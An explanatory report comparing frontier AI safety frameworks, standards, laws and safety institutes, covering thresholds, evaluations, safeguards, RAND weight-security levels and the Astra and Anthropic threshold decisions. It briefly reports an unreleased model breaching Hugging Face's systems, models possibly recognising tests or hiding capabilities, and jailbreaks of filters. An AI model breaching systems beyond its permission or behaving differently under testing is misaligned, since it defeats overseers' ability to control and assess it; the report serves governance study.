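# How frontier AI safety frameworks, standards and safety institutes differ in their guidance, and why

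## The documents, who issues them and the terms they share

Several sets of safety guidance apply to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The developers write some of this guidance themselves, and standards bodies, lawmakers and regulators write more. Government institutes that test the models also publish their methods and findings. Much of the guidance concerns severe harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. The documents overlap a good deal but differ on which capabilities are dangerous, what developers must test for and what safeguards should follow.

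How dangerous a model's help with biological weapons is depends on what the person could have done without it, and three leading developers have chosen different baselines for that comparison. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* compares the model's help for novices with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind preferred a "baseline without generative AI" in version 3.0 of its policy, which the testing nonprofit METR quotes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a world with only "the best AI models as of 2023", but only for novel weapons. For known weapons, it names no baseline and refers to models that "significantly help" people with basic technical training.

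The first two are probably close in practice, since hardly anyone was asking a chatbot for laboratory advice in 2021, but the third is different. *Uplift* is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with a stated baseline of other resources. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team completes some dangerous laboratory task 5 times in 100 with the tools of 2021, 15 times with the chatbots of 2023 and 20 times with a new model. The uplift is 15 percentage points on the older baseline and 5 on the newer one. A company using the older baseline could reasonably find the result alarming, while a company using the newer one finds the same result mild.

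All three baselines stay fixed as the technology advances. A developer could instead consider *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what other available models already pose. Marginal risk falls whenever a competitor releases a comparable model, so a model could be far more dangerous than any from 2021 and still add almost no risk by this measure.

### Four kinds of issuer

The bodies that issue these documents have different *mandates*. A mandate is the job a document or body exists to do, including whom it covers and what powers it has.

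Developers publish *safety frameworks*, which are policies on how a company will assess and limit severe risks from its own models. METR counted twelve in December 2025. Developers revise them often. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The May update revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, according to the company's change log (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework since May 2024. The newest it lists is version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google, 2026), and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still used that version's vocabulary in October.

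OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets its legal duties. When the *Frontier Governance Framework* came out, OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company has since begun rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another came close to a critical level of hacking ability.

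Standards bodies write for a much wider audience. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an AI Risk Management Framework that any organisation may use, whether it trains frontier models or buys software to sort job applications. ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, jointly publish ISO/IEC 42001, a *management system standard*. It covers how an organisation sets policy, assigns duties and reviews itself, but places no limits on the product.

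Regulators are the only issuers here that can compel anyone. The European Commission, in *AI Act*, describes the European Union's law as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere. The Act has its own term, *systemic risk*, for large-scale harm arising from the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice gives the developers of those models a way to show that they comply. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Company frameworks initially influenced lawmakers. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, says in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that they served as a foundation for the California law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Act.

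Even the term a company uses for the worst outcomes changes between its legal and voluntary documents. OpenAI's legal framework includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's voluntary policy gives existential threats as an example of "catastrophic risk" but sets no figure, and it leaves the statutory definitions to separate compliance documents.

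*Safety institutes* are government bodies that test advanced AI models and publish their methods and findings. The two most relevant here, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of NIST), do not license models.

| Document | Issuer | Version and date | Whom it covers | Does it bind? | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Anthropic | No | Anthropic; outside reviewers for some risk reports |
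| Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | 2, 15 April 2025; rewrite under way | OpenAI | No | OpenAI's internal advisory group and board |
| Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI | 28 May 2026 | OpenAI | Through the laws it serves | OpenAI; the regulators behind those laws |
| Frontier Safety Framework | Google | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Google | No | Google |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | 1.0, January 2023 | Any organisation working with AI | No | Nobody |
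| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | First edition, December 2023 | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Only if a contract or customer demands it | Private certification auditors |
| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (safety and security chapter) | European Commission, from independent experts' drafts | July 2025 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Signing is optional; the AI Act binds | The Commission's AI Office |
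| Senate Bill 53 | State of California | Signed September 2025; in force January 2026 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Yes | California's attorney general |
| Test reports and methods | UK AI Security Institute; US CAISI | No single version | Nobody; developers give access by agreement | No | Nobody |

The "No" beside the company policies needs qualifying, because a developer that publishes a framework to satisfy Senate Bill 53 must then comply with it. This makes commitments the company wrote itself legally binding. OpenAI uses the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet this legal duty and keeps the *Preparedness Framework* voluntary where it goes further than the law.

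### From a risk to a decision

Most of the documents that deal with severe risk share the same steps: identify a risk, set a threshold, evaluate the model, apply safeguards, judge the remaining risk, and decide. OpenAI went through these steps publicly in August and September 2026 with a model called Astra.

The risk in that case was cyberattack. Developers identify risks by *threat modelling*, or working out how a model could contribute to severe harm. The most common threats in the twelve policies METR compared were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

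For each risk the developer then sets a *capability threshold*, a described level of model ability at which a document calls for stronger safeguards or further assessment. OpenAI calls these High and Critical thresholds, Google calls them Critical Capability Levels and sets lower "tracked" levels beneath some of them, and the EU Code calls them systemic risk tiers. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity roughly describes a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

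An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, and developers use it to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. The result depends heavily on *elicitation*, the effort to bring out the model's full ability, for example by giving it tools or further training. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. OpenAI therefore treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what users might later get out of the model. It has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not show that they were under it. For example, OpenAI announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

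*Safeguards* are measures that lower risk, either in how a developer offers a model to users or in how it protects the model's weights from theft. At the Critical level, OpenAI also requires them during development, even if it plans no release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what this involved. The company tightened the isolation of its research systems from the internet and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. By OpenAI's figures, monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August.

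*Residual risk* is the danger that remains after these measures. OpenAI assesses its scale and probability, and does not deploy a model if the risk exceeds the acceptable level unless further measures reduce it. It also documents why it considers the risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. A *safety case* is a fuller version of such a document, giving a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic has moved toward this approach. Earlier versions of its policy prescribed fixed packages of protections, but its recommendations for the whole industry now call on developers to make "a strong argument" that specific harms are unlikely.

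At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group then makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides and a committee of the board oversees them. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold, the first it had placed there, and described the stronger safeguards for its release. That conclusion was supposed to trigger the safeguards, but OpenAI had put many of them in place weeks earlier. This order seems right when the test results are ambiguous and the model already exists.

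Some documents leave out part of the chain. METR found that all twelve company policies include measures for safe deployment, nine include capability thresholds and seven commit to full elicitation. NIST and ISO/IEC set no threshold, so an organisation following their guidance decides for itself how much risk to tolerate.

### RAND's five security levels

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, ranks protection against this theft on its own scale. The levels run from SL1 to SL5, according to the strength of attacker each should withstand.

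| Security level | Attacker it should withstand | Rough scale of one attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
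| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's security levels are easy to confuse with the labels in company frameworks. Anthropic's "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3) combines limits on use with security for the model weights, and does not correspond to RAND's SL3. Google's current framework applies "Security Level 2+" to weapons, cyberattack and manipulation capabilities (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the plus stands for extra measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who are not states. RAND puts roughly these attackers at SL3, so Google is presumably promising some defence against them but not the full SL3. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in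 line with RAND SL4" for models that help to create novel weapons or that automate AI research, but does not unconditionally commit to it itself.

### The Seoul commitments

Companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023. Governments took up the idea at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more have joined since. Each signatory promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and to explain how the company would keep risks below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

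That last promise is strong, but it depends on terms that each company defined for itself. The commitments did not specify which dangerous capabilities every framework had to cover, which tests every model had to undergo or what level of harm counted as intolerable. They suggested input from home governments "as appropriate" and set no penalty for missing the deadline. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR had found published policies from twelve companies. Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while that of Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, covered malware, child sexual exploitation and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination.

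## Why developers set their own thresholds

The Seoul commitments left each company to decide which risks were intolerable. Developers have a reasonable case for this arrangement, starting with their knowledge of their own models. They can test a model before anyone else sees it, and they hold the training records and internal results that an outsider would need to judge it. OpenAI, for example, warned about Astra before releasing it. This knowledge is a strong reason for developers to run the tests but a weaker one for them to choose the thresholds, because someone can know a model well without knowing how much danger the public should accept.

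Fixed rules also age quickly. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. By early 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out tasks in many steps without help. According to the policy's change log, Anthropic had required itself to use 1% of computing power for elicitation and to keep a sixfold buffer before the next threshold. It dropped both rules in October 2024, along with a three-month testing schedule that had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it decided that the level it had chosen did not call for them. A law containing those rules would have needed amending after thirteen months, although the company that judged them obsolete was also the one that found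 them inconvenient.

The third part of the case is that most frameworks make conditional promises, in which the developer commits to do Y if a model can do X. A company might promise not to release a model able to help amateurs make biological weapons until it has strong filters in place. It can keep working in the meantime, because current models may not be close to that ability. But it has a reason to build the filters early, because otherwise it might have to stop if its next model has that ability.

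Holden Karnofsky, whom GovAI credits with leading the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, worked with METR on the original idea in 2023. He describes the aims as pushing companies to prepare, trying out practices that regulators could later adopt, and building agreement about the risks. In his view, none of this required unbreakable promises, because the embarrassment of missing a public target would put much of the necessary pressure on companies. He also maintains that a voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal, but accepts that Anthropic let many people think it had promised one.

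Some evidence suggests that the pressure worked. Anthropic credits its policy with the development of classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and it put the full ASL-3 protections into effect in May 2025. In Karnofsky's account, a published target helped because resisting *jailbreaks*, the tricks users employ to get round a model's restrictions, took work from many teams with different managers and priorities. Engineers had to fit the filters into live products, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and partner companies selling the model had to run the same filters. Karnofsky doubts that Anthropic would have managed this without something like the policy, but he is less sure that it was worth all the effort.

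### How the three best-known frameworks work

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the simplest structure. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and has two levels of concern, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical one creates a new route "with no ready precedent", as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A High rating requires safeguards before deployment and suitable security during development. A Critical rating, as with Astra, also requires the wider safeguards during development. The consequences of each rating are clear, so most of the difficulty lies in deciding which rating a model deserves.

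Google DeepMind identifies the main routes by which a model could cause severe harm, then sets a Critical Capability Level for each at the minimum set of capabilities it would require. The company has separate levels for misuse, for machine-learning research and for *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. In principle, a model that lacks one of the required capabilities cannot cause the harm by that route, but it might still do so by a route the company has not identified. The lower Tracked Capability Levels presumably give the company earlier warning.

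Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has become the most complicated of the three. It lists four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For each, it gives the safeguards Anthropic expects to adopt whatever its competitors do, and those it thinks the whole industry would have to adopt to keep catastrophic risk low.

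Anthropic's plans for itself are close to its recommendations for the industry on known weapons, where it expects to meet its own recommendation. They differ widely on automated research. Anthropic recommends that a developer show that even users backed by leading states, and even its own chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to pursue ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish what it finds. These measures are useful, but a company could complete all of them and still be unable to show that its models could not be used in this way.

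Two further documents are supposed to keep the company making progress on safety. The first, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is a public list of goals, which Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable and does not treat as hard commitments. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set the goal of finding jailbreaks of its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find such flaws, by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* give the date of completion as 6 October 2026, after a comparison with bounties run between April and September. Anthropic also designed the comparison and judged the result.

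Anthropic issues Risk Reports every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that it uses only internally. Each report must estimate the residual risk, explain whether the benefits justify it and describe any changes to safeguards. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk.

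Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how much detail is involved. Its argument about misalignment has eight main claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would weaken the evidence from those tests. The report also includes a review in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, evaluates the assessment.

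### The other published policies

METR compared nine elements across the twelve policies available in December 2025. The table below covers the policies as they stood then, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. Both have since been replaced, and other companies may have revised theirs too.

| Element | Policies that include it | Policies that do not |
|---|---|---|
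| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| Accountability measures | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
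| Full elicitation in evaluations | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

Every company described its safeguards and promised to update its policy. Fewer said when they would stop developing a model or committed to testing it at full strength. Those two commitments are probably the most expensive to keep, since the first can halt a product and the second makes a test more likely to reveal a reason to halt it. However, a count like this is a rough guide, because detailed and vague commitments count equally.

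Meta and Microsoft included all nine elements but built their thresholds differently from the three leading developers. In the passages that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reproduces, Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes and asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to cause them. It promises to stop development if a model reaches the critical level and the company cannot reduce the risk. Its policy has no threshold for automated AI research. Microsoft covers automated research as part of what it calls advanced autonomy. It grades each capability as low, medium, high or critical and prefers descriptions to numbers, because it considers the science of risk assessment too young for anything more rigid.

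xAI went the other way and relied heavily on numerical benchmarks. A number is easier for outsiders to check than a phrase like "meaningful uplift", though a benchmark score can be a poor stand-in for the danger it is supposed to measure. The company also left itself room by describing thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Amazon had critical thresholds much like those of the leading developers and would hold back a dangerous model from deployment, but gave no conditions for halting development. NVIDIA, which is mainly a chip company, did the reverse. It based its risk categories on a model's capabilities, intended use and degree of autonomy, and included large-scale unlawful discrimination alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

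### Anthropic's collective action argument

METR counted Anthropic among the companies with conditions for halting both development and deployment, but that classification would be harder to make today. In May 2025 Anthropic still described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, removed that general promise, leaving narrower commitments to delay that depend on what competitors are doing.

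Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk from AI depends on what every leading developer does. If one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses influence and the ability to study the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this has not yet happened but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

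Experience had also undermined the hope that thresholds would bring companies and governments to agreement. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models become available before such trials produce results. Governments were unlikely to act on such ambiguous evidence, and Anthropic expected to need some safeguards that no company could put in place alone. RAND's report, for example, describes SL5 security as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

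The argument establishes that one company cannot guarantee a safe level of risk for the world, but a company could still promise to limit the risk from its own models. Anthropic could have kept that narrower promise, and its reason for dropping it rests on a prediction that the world would be worse off if Anthropic fell behind. Someone who doubts that Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes other companies safer has little reason to accept the conclusion.

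Another argument for the change, which does not depend on that prediction, is that a commitment to take a drastic step can bias the assessment that triggers it. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below the threshold or that safeguards were on track, although he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls.

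GovAI reacted badly to the rewrite at first but became more positive on a closer reading. It saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and eventually use an escape clause, or drop it openly and offer more transparency. GovAI preferred the last, partly because it had never thought a pause likely. It also noted that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place. It objected that under the new arrangement the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. It suggested some promises that Anthropic could easily have made regardless of its rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

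GovAI was more worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like Risk Reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, inadvertently gives some support to this worry in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he argues that good practices spread through competition for staff. When recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies soon take an interest in it. If rivals watch Anthropic that closely, they will also notice when it drops a commitment.

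### The policy in use, autumn 2026

On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold for automated research under its new policy, which roughly means AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged with some uncertainty that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

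In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration below a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version that the figure was 1.97, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. With a margin that small, the decision depended on judgement as much as measurement. Anthropic's redactions also prevented METR from sharing some of the forecasts it had seen, so the public had to take part of the assessment on trust.

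Reaching the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop, but the company did slow down. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei revealed on 30 November that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later ones. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had also paused general release of new advanced models.

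Karnofsky had written in February that he did not expect any leading company to slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Amodei considers a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So Anthropic evidently can accept some of the disadvantage of acting alone, even if it will not promise to. But nobody outside the company could have counted on the delay or enforced it.

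Amodei wants legislation that would bind his competitors too. His proposals include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. GovAI had argued months earlier that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believed its own account of the problem.

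## Why standards bodies govern the process and not the model

Standards bodies write for almost everyone who uses AI, while the legislation Amodei wants would bind only a handful of companies. A hospital that buys software to read scans worries about missed tumours, a bank about wrongly refused loans, and an AI laboratory about helping someone make a weapon. No single limit on acceptable harm would make sense for all of them, but they can use the same method, so NIST and ISO/IEC set procedures and no threshold.

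NIST says in *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which is the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear in pursuit of its aims. It says organisations should follow the limits that laws or their own industries already set, and define a reasonable tolerance where none exist. The drafting process probably also favoured this approach. More than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, and a group that size can agree on a procedure more easily than on a numerical limit.

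NIST's advice works well when somebody else supplies the limits. For example, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which oversees national banks in the US, has given its examiners a framework with its own risk tiers and controls for banks' use of AI. Medical device makers have their own risk standard, ISO 14971. But a frontier developer looking for a similar limit on help with biological weapons will mostly find its own safety framework, so following NIST's advice means relying on a threshold it wrote itself.

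NIST makes one exception. It says that where "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. As written, this is stricter than the company policies that have no conditions for halting development, but the organisation itself judges whether a risk is catastrophic and when it is being managed sufficiently.

### The NIST framework and its Generative AI Profile

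NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* divides AI risk management into four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and lists 72 outcomes under them. Suppose the hospital uses it for the scan-reading software. Under Govern, the hospital makes its executives responsible for decisions about AI risk, trains staff and keeps an inventory of its AI systems. Govern applies across the other three functions, and NIST expects most users to start with it.

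Under Map, the hospital writes down what the software is for, who will rely on it, what could go wrong, and how likely and how large each harm would be. It also records its risk tolerance, perhaps as the share of tumours it would accept the software missing. It should then know enough to make a first decision about whether to go ahead.

Under Measure, the hospital tests the software in conditions like those on its wards and involves assessors who did not build it. NIST wants the hospital to demonstrate that the system is safe, that it can fail safely and that the remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". The hospital should also document any risk it cannot measure. Under Manage, it decides whether to proceed, plans its response to the most serious risks and makes sure somebody can switch the software off. Possible responses include reducing, transferring, avoiding or accepting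 a risk.

An organisation may pick whichever of the 72 outcomes suit it, since NIST does not intend them as a checklist. This makes the framework usable by a small clinic, but two companies can both follow it and have few practices in common. In 2023 NIST also had no evidence that the framework made AI systems more trustworthy, and it left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work.

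The framework becomes more specific through *profiles*, which apply it to a particular technology or setting. The most relevant one here is the Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024 as NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). It covers twelve risks, starting with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and going on to false statements, privacy, bias, hacking and copyright. Several of its suggestions would look familiar to anyone who has read a company safety framework:

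- Before developing a highly capable model, write a plan for testing it regularly for dangerous weapons and hacking abilities.
- Set minimum thresholds for approving deployment.
- Prepare a plan to halt development or deployment if the risk becomes unacceptable.
- Involve national security professionals where a system may threaten national security.
- Protect whistleblowers who report a well-supported danger to public safety.

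NIST suggests that organisations set thresholds but does not say where. It also limited the profile to risks with existing evidence, leaving out speculative risks from more advanced systems. That seemed cautious in 2024, when NIST cited research in which language models gave people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine did. Less than a year later, Anthropic had put its ASL-3 protections into effect. NIST's twelve risks also do not include automated research, where Anthropic has since met its own threshold, or models that pursue aims of their own.

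NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) in response to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to an update to the framework's web edition. NIST still described the new version as in progress in August 2026. The deletions would affect parts of the current text, such as its outcomes on workforce diversity, but would not add a capability threshold.

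NIST has started on further profiles. It released a concept note for one on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, in April 2026, and has a preliminary draft on AI and cybersecurity. In November it released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment, which comes closer to the concerns of frontier developers but deals with measurement. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to use in place of "artificial intelligence", as *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports. The AI Risk Management Framework kept its old name on NIST's website after the order.

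### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 covers many of the same topics, but an organisation must meet all of its main clauses to be certified. The standard follows a cycle called *plan-do-check-act*, which ISO also uses in its standards for quality and information security. An organisation plans how to manage its AI risks, carries out the plan, checks the results and corrects what went wrong, then starts again.

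| Stage | Clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 | What the organisation does | Closest NIST functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 4 Context, 5 Leadership, 6 Planning | Decides which activities the system covers, sets an AI policy, assigns responsibility and defines which risks are acceptable | Govern, Map |
| Do | 7 Support, 8 Operation | Provides people and records, assesses risks and impacts, and applies its chosen controls | Map, Measure, Manage |
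| Check | 9 Performance evaluation | Monitors results, runs internal audits and has senior management review them | Measure, Govern |
| Act | 10 Improvement | Corrects failures, looks for their causes and updates the system | Manage |

The controls come from Annex A, a list of 38 measures in nine areas. They include a way for staff to report concerns, records of where training data came from, event logs, testing, and plans for telling users about incidents. An organisation compares its plans with this list and may leave out a control if it can justify doing so. It explains which controls it has included or left out in a *statement of applicability*.

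ISO writes the standard but does not certify anyone. A company hires a private certification body, whose auditors typically read the documents first and then return to check whether staff follow them. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. It covers only the activities the company chooses to include, so a customer needs to read its scope. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate.

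NIST has published a *crosswalk* between the two documents, a table that matches the outcomes in one to the clauses of the other. arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, a reference page for software architects, lists similar tables for the EU AI Act and the OECD's AI principles. Companies can use these tables to avoid duplicating work. For instance, an impact assessment written for an ISO auditor also works for much of NIST's Map function. But a crosswalk can't add a limit that both documents lack.

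### A certified developer with a dangerous model

Suppose a developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate trains a new model and tests it on people with little laboratory experience. With the tools of 2021, they complete a crucial step in making a pathogen in 10 attempts out of 100. With the model they manage 30. (The numbers are invented.)

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the developer must already have criteria for separating acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It must assess how likely and how severe the harm would be, including how foreseeable misuse would affect society. It must then choose how to treat the risk, compare its controls with Annex A, and get the responsible managers to approve both the plan and any remaining risk. It must also keep records of these steps. An auditor should record a failure if the developer skipped the assessment or ignored its own criteria, and the developer could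 lose its certificate if it did not correct the problem.

The NIST framework is voluntary. A developer that followed the Generative AI Profile would have a test plan, a threshold for approving release and a plan to halt. Independent assessors would probably have examined the result. If the developer concluded that the risk was catastrophic, NIST would advise it to stop until it could manage the risk.

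Neither document forbids the developer to release the model, and neither sets a minimum strength for the filters or a RAND security level for the weights. If the developer's criteria accept a rise of 20 percentage points, and the right managers have signed, the developer can sell access to the model or even publish the weights and keep its certificate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is much stricter about a model rated High.

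An annual audit suits a hospital that changes its software every few years, but a frontier developer may release several models between audits. Developers also change their policies quickly, so by the time an auditor arrives, the developer may well have replaced the rules that applied when it released a model.

### What the Oxford comparison found

Company frameworks have the opposite weakness, in that they are specific about danger but often vague about reasoning. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, as they stood in 2025, with risk management standards, mainly the general ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894. It does not examine ISO/IEC 42001 in detail, because that standard covers a whole management system and risk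 management is only one part of it.

Standards and company safety frameworks both assign responsibility, assess risks against some criterion, act on the result and revise their methods. They differ first in how they find risks. Standards give an organisation a procedure for identifying them, which should cover the sources of risk, the people affected and the limits of the organisation's own knowledge. Companies mostly start from a fixed list of dangers, such as weapons and cyberattacks. A list is quicker to use and focuses attention on the worst known dangers, but a company that relies on it could miss one that isn't on it.

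Standards and company frameworks differ most over thresholds. In the standards, a risk criterion refers to the severity and likelihood of an outcome. Aviation regulators, for example, accept a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours. Company thresholds usually describe an ability instead, and Ziosi and colleagues found that companies rarely explain how likely harm becomes once a model has that ability. It is also unclear whether the same level is equally dangerous for different risks. A "High" in biology and a "High" in cybersecurity might represent very different numbers of expected deaths.

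Companies rely heavily on model evaluations, but often don't make clear how a score translates into a level of risk or how they combine several kinds of evidence. Standards require both steps in principle, but general standards give little detail on how to do them. Techniques such as fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back through the failures that could cause it, have rarely been tried on frontier AI.

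The companies are ahead of general risk standards on practical measures. Some run a quick check for early signs of danger and reserve expensive tests for models that show them, which the standards rarely include. Some give a model extra tools during tests to approximate what users will later build with it. Their frameworks also describe filters against misuse, staged releases, outside testing and channels for reporting serious incidents, few of which appear in the general standards. ISO reviews its standards every five years, so it would struggle to keep them current even if they included such techniques.

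Ziosi and colleagues propose future standards for frontier AI that would combine the two. A developer would keep its capability thresholds but would have to justify them, connect them to severity and likelihood, and make the levels consistent across risks. It would state in advance the possible responses to a bad result, from strengthening safeguards to stopping development. It would also assess the risk before and after applying safeguards, and specify when it must bring in outside experts.

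Much of this seems achievable, and Anthropic's Risk Reports, which began after the memo, already do some of it. Estimating likelihood is much harder. Aviation's figure is based on an enormous number of flights, and no comparable data exists for pandemics caused with the help of AI. A company that had to give a probability might produce a number with little evidence behind it. The memo allows for this by asking companies to explain how they handle uncertainty and why they chose words or numbers. That would still be better than a threshold with no explanation.

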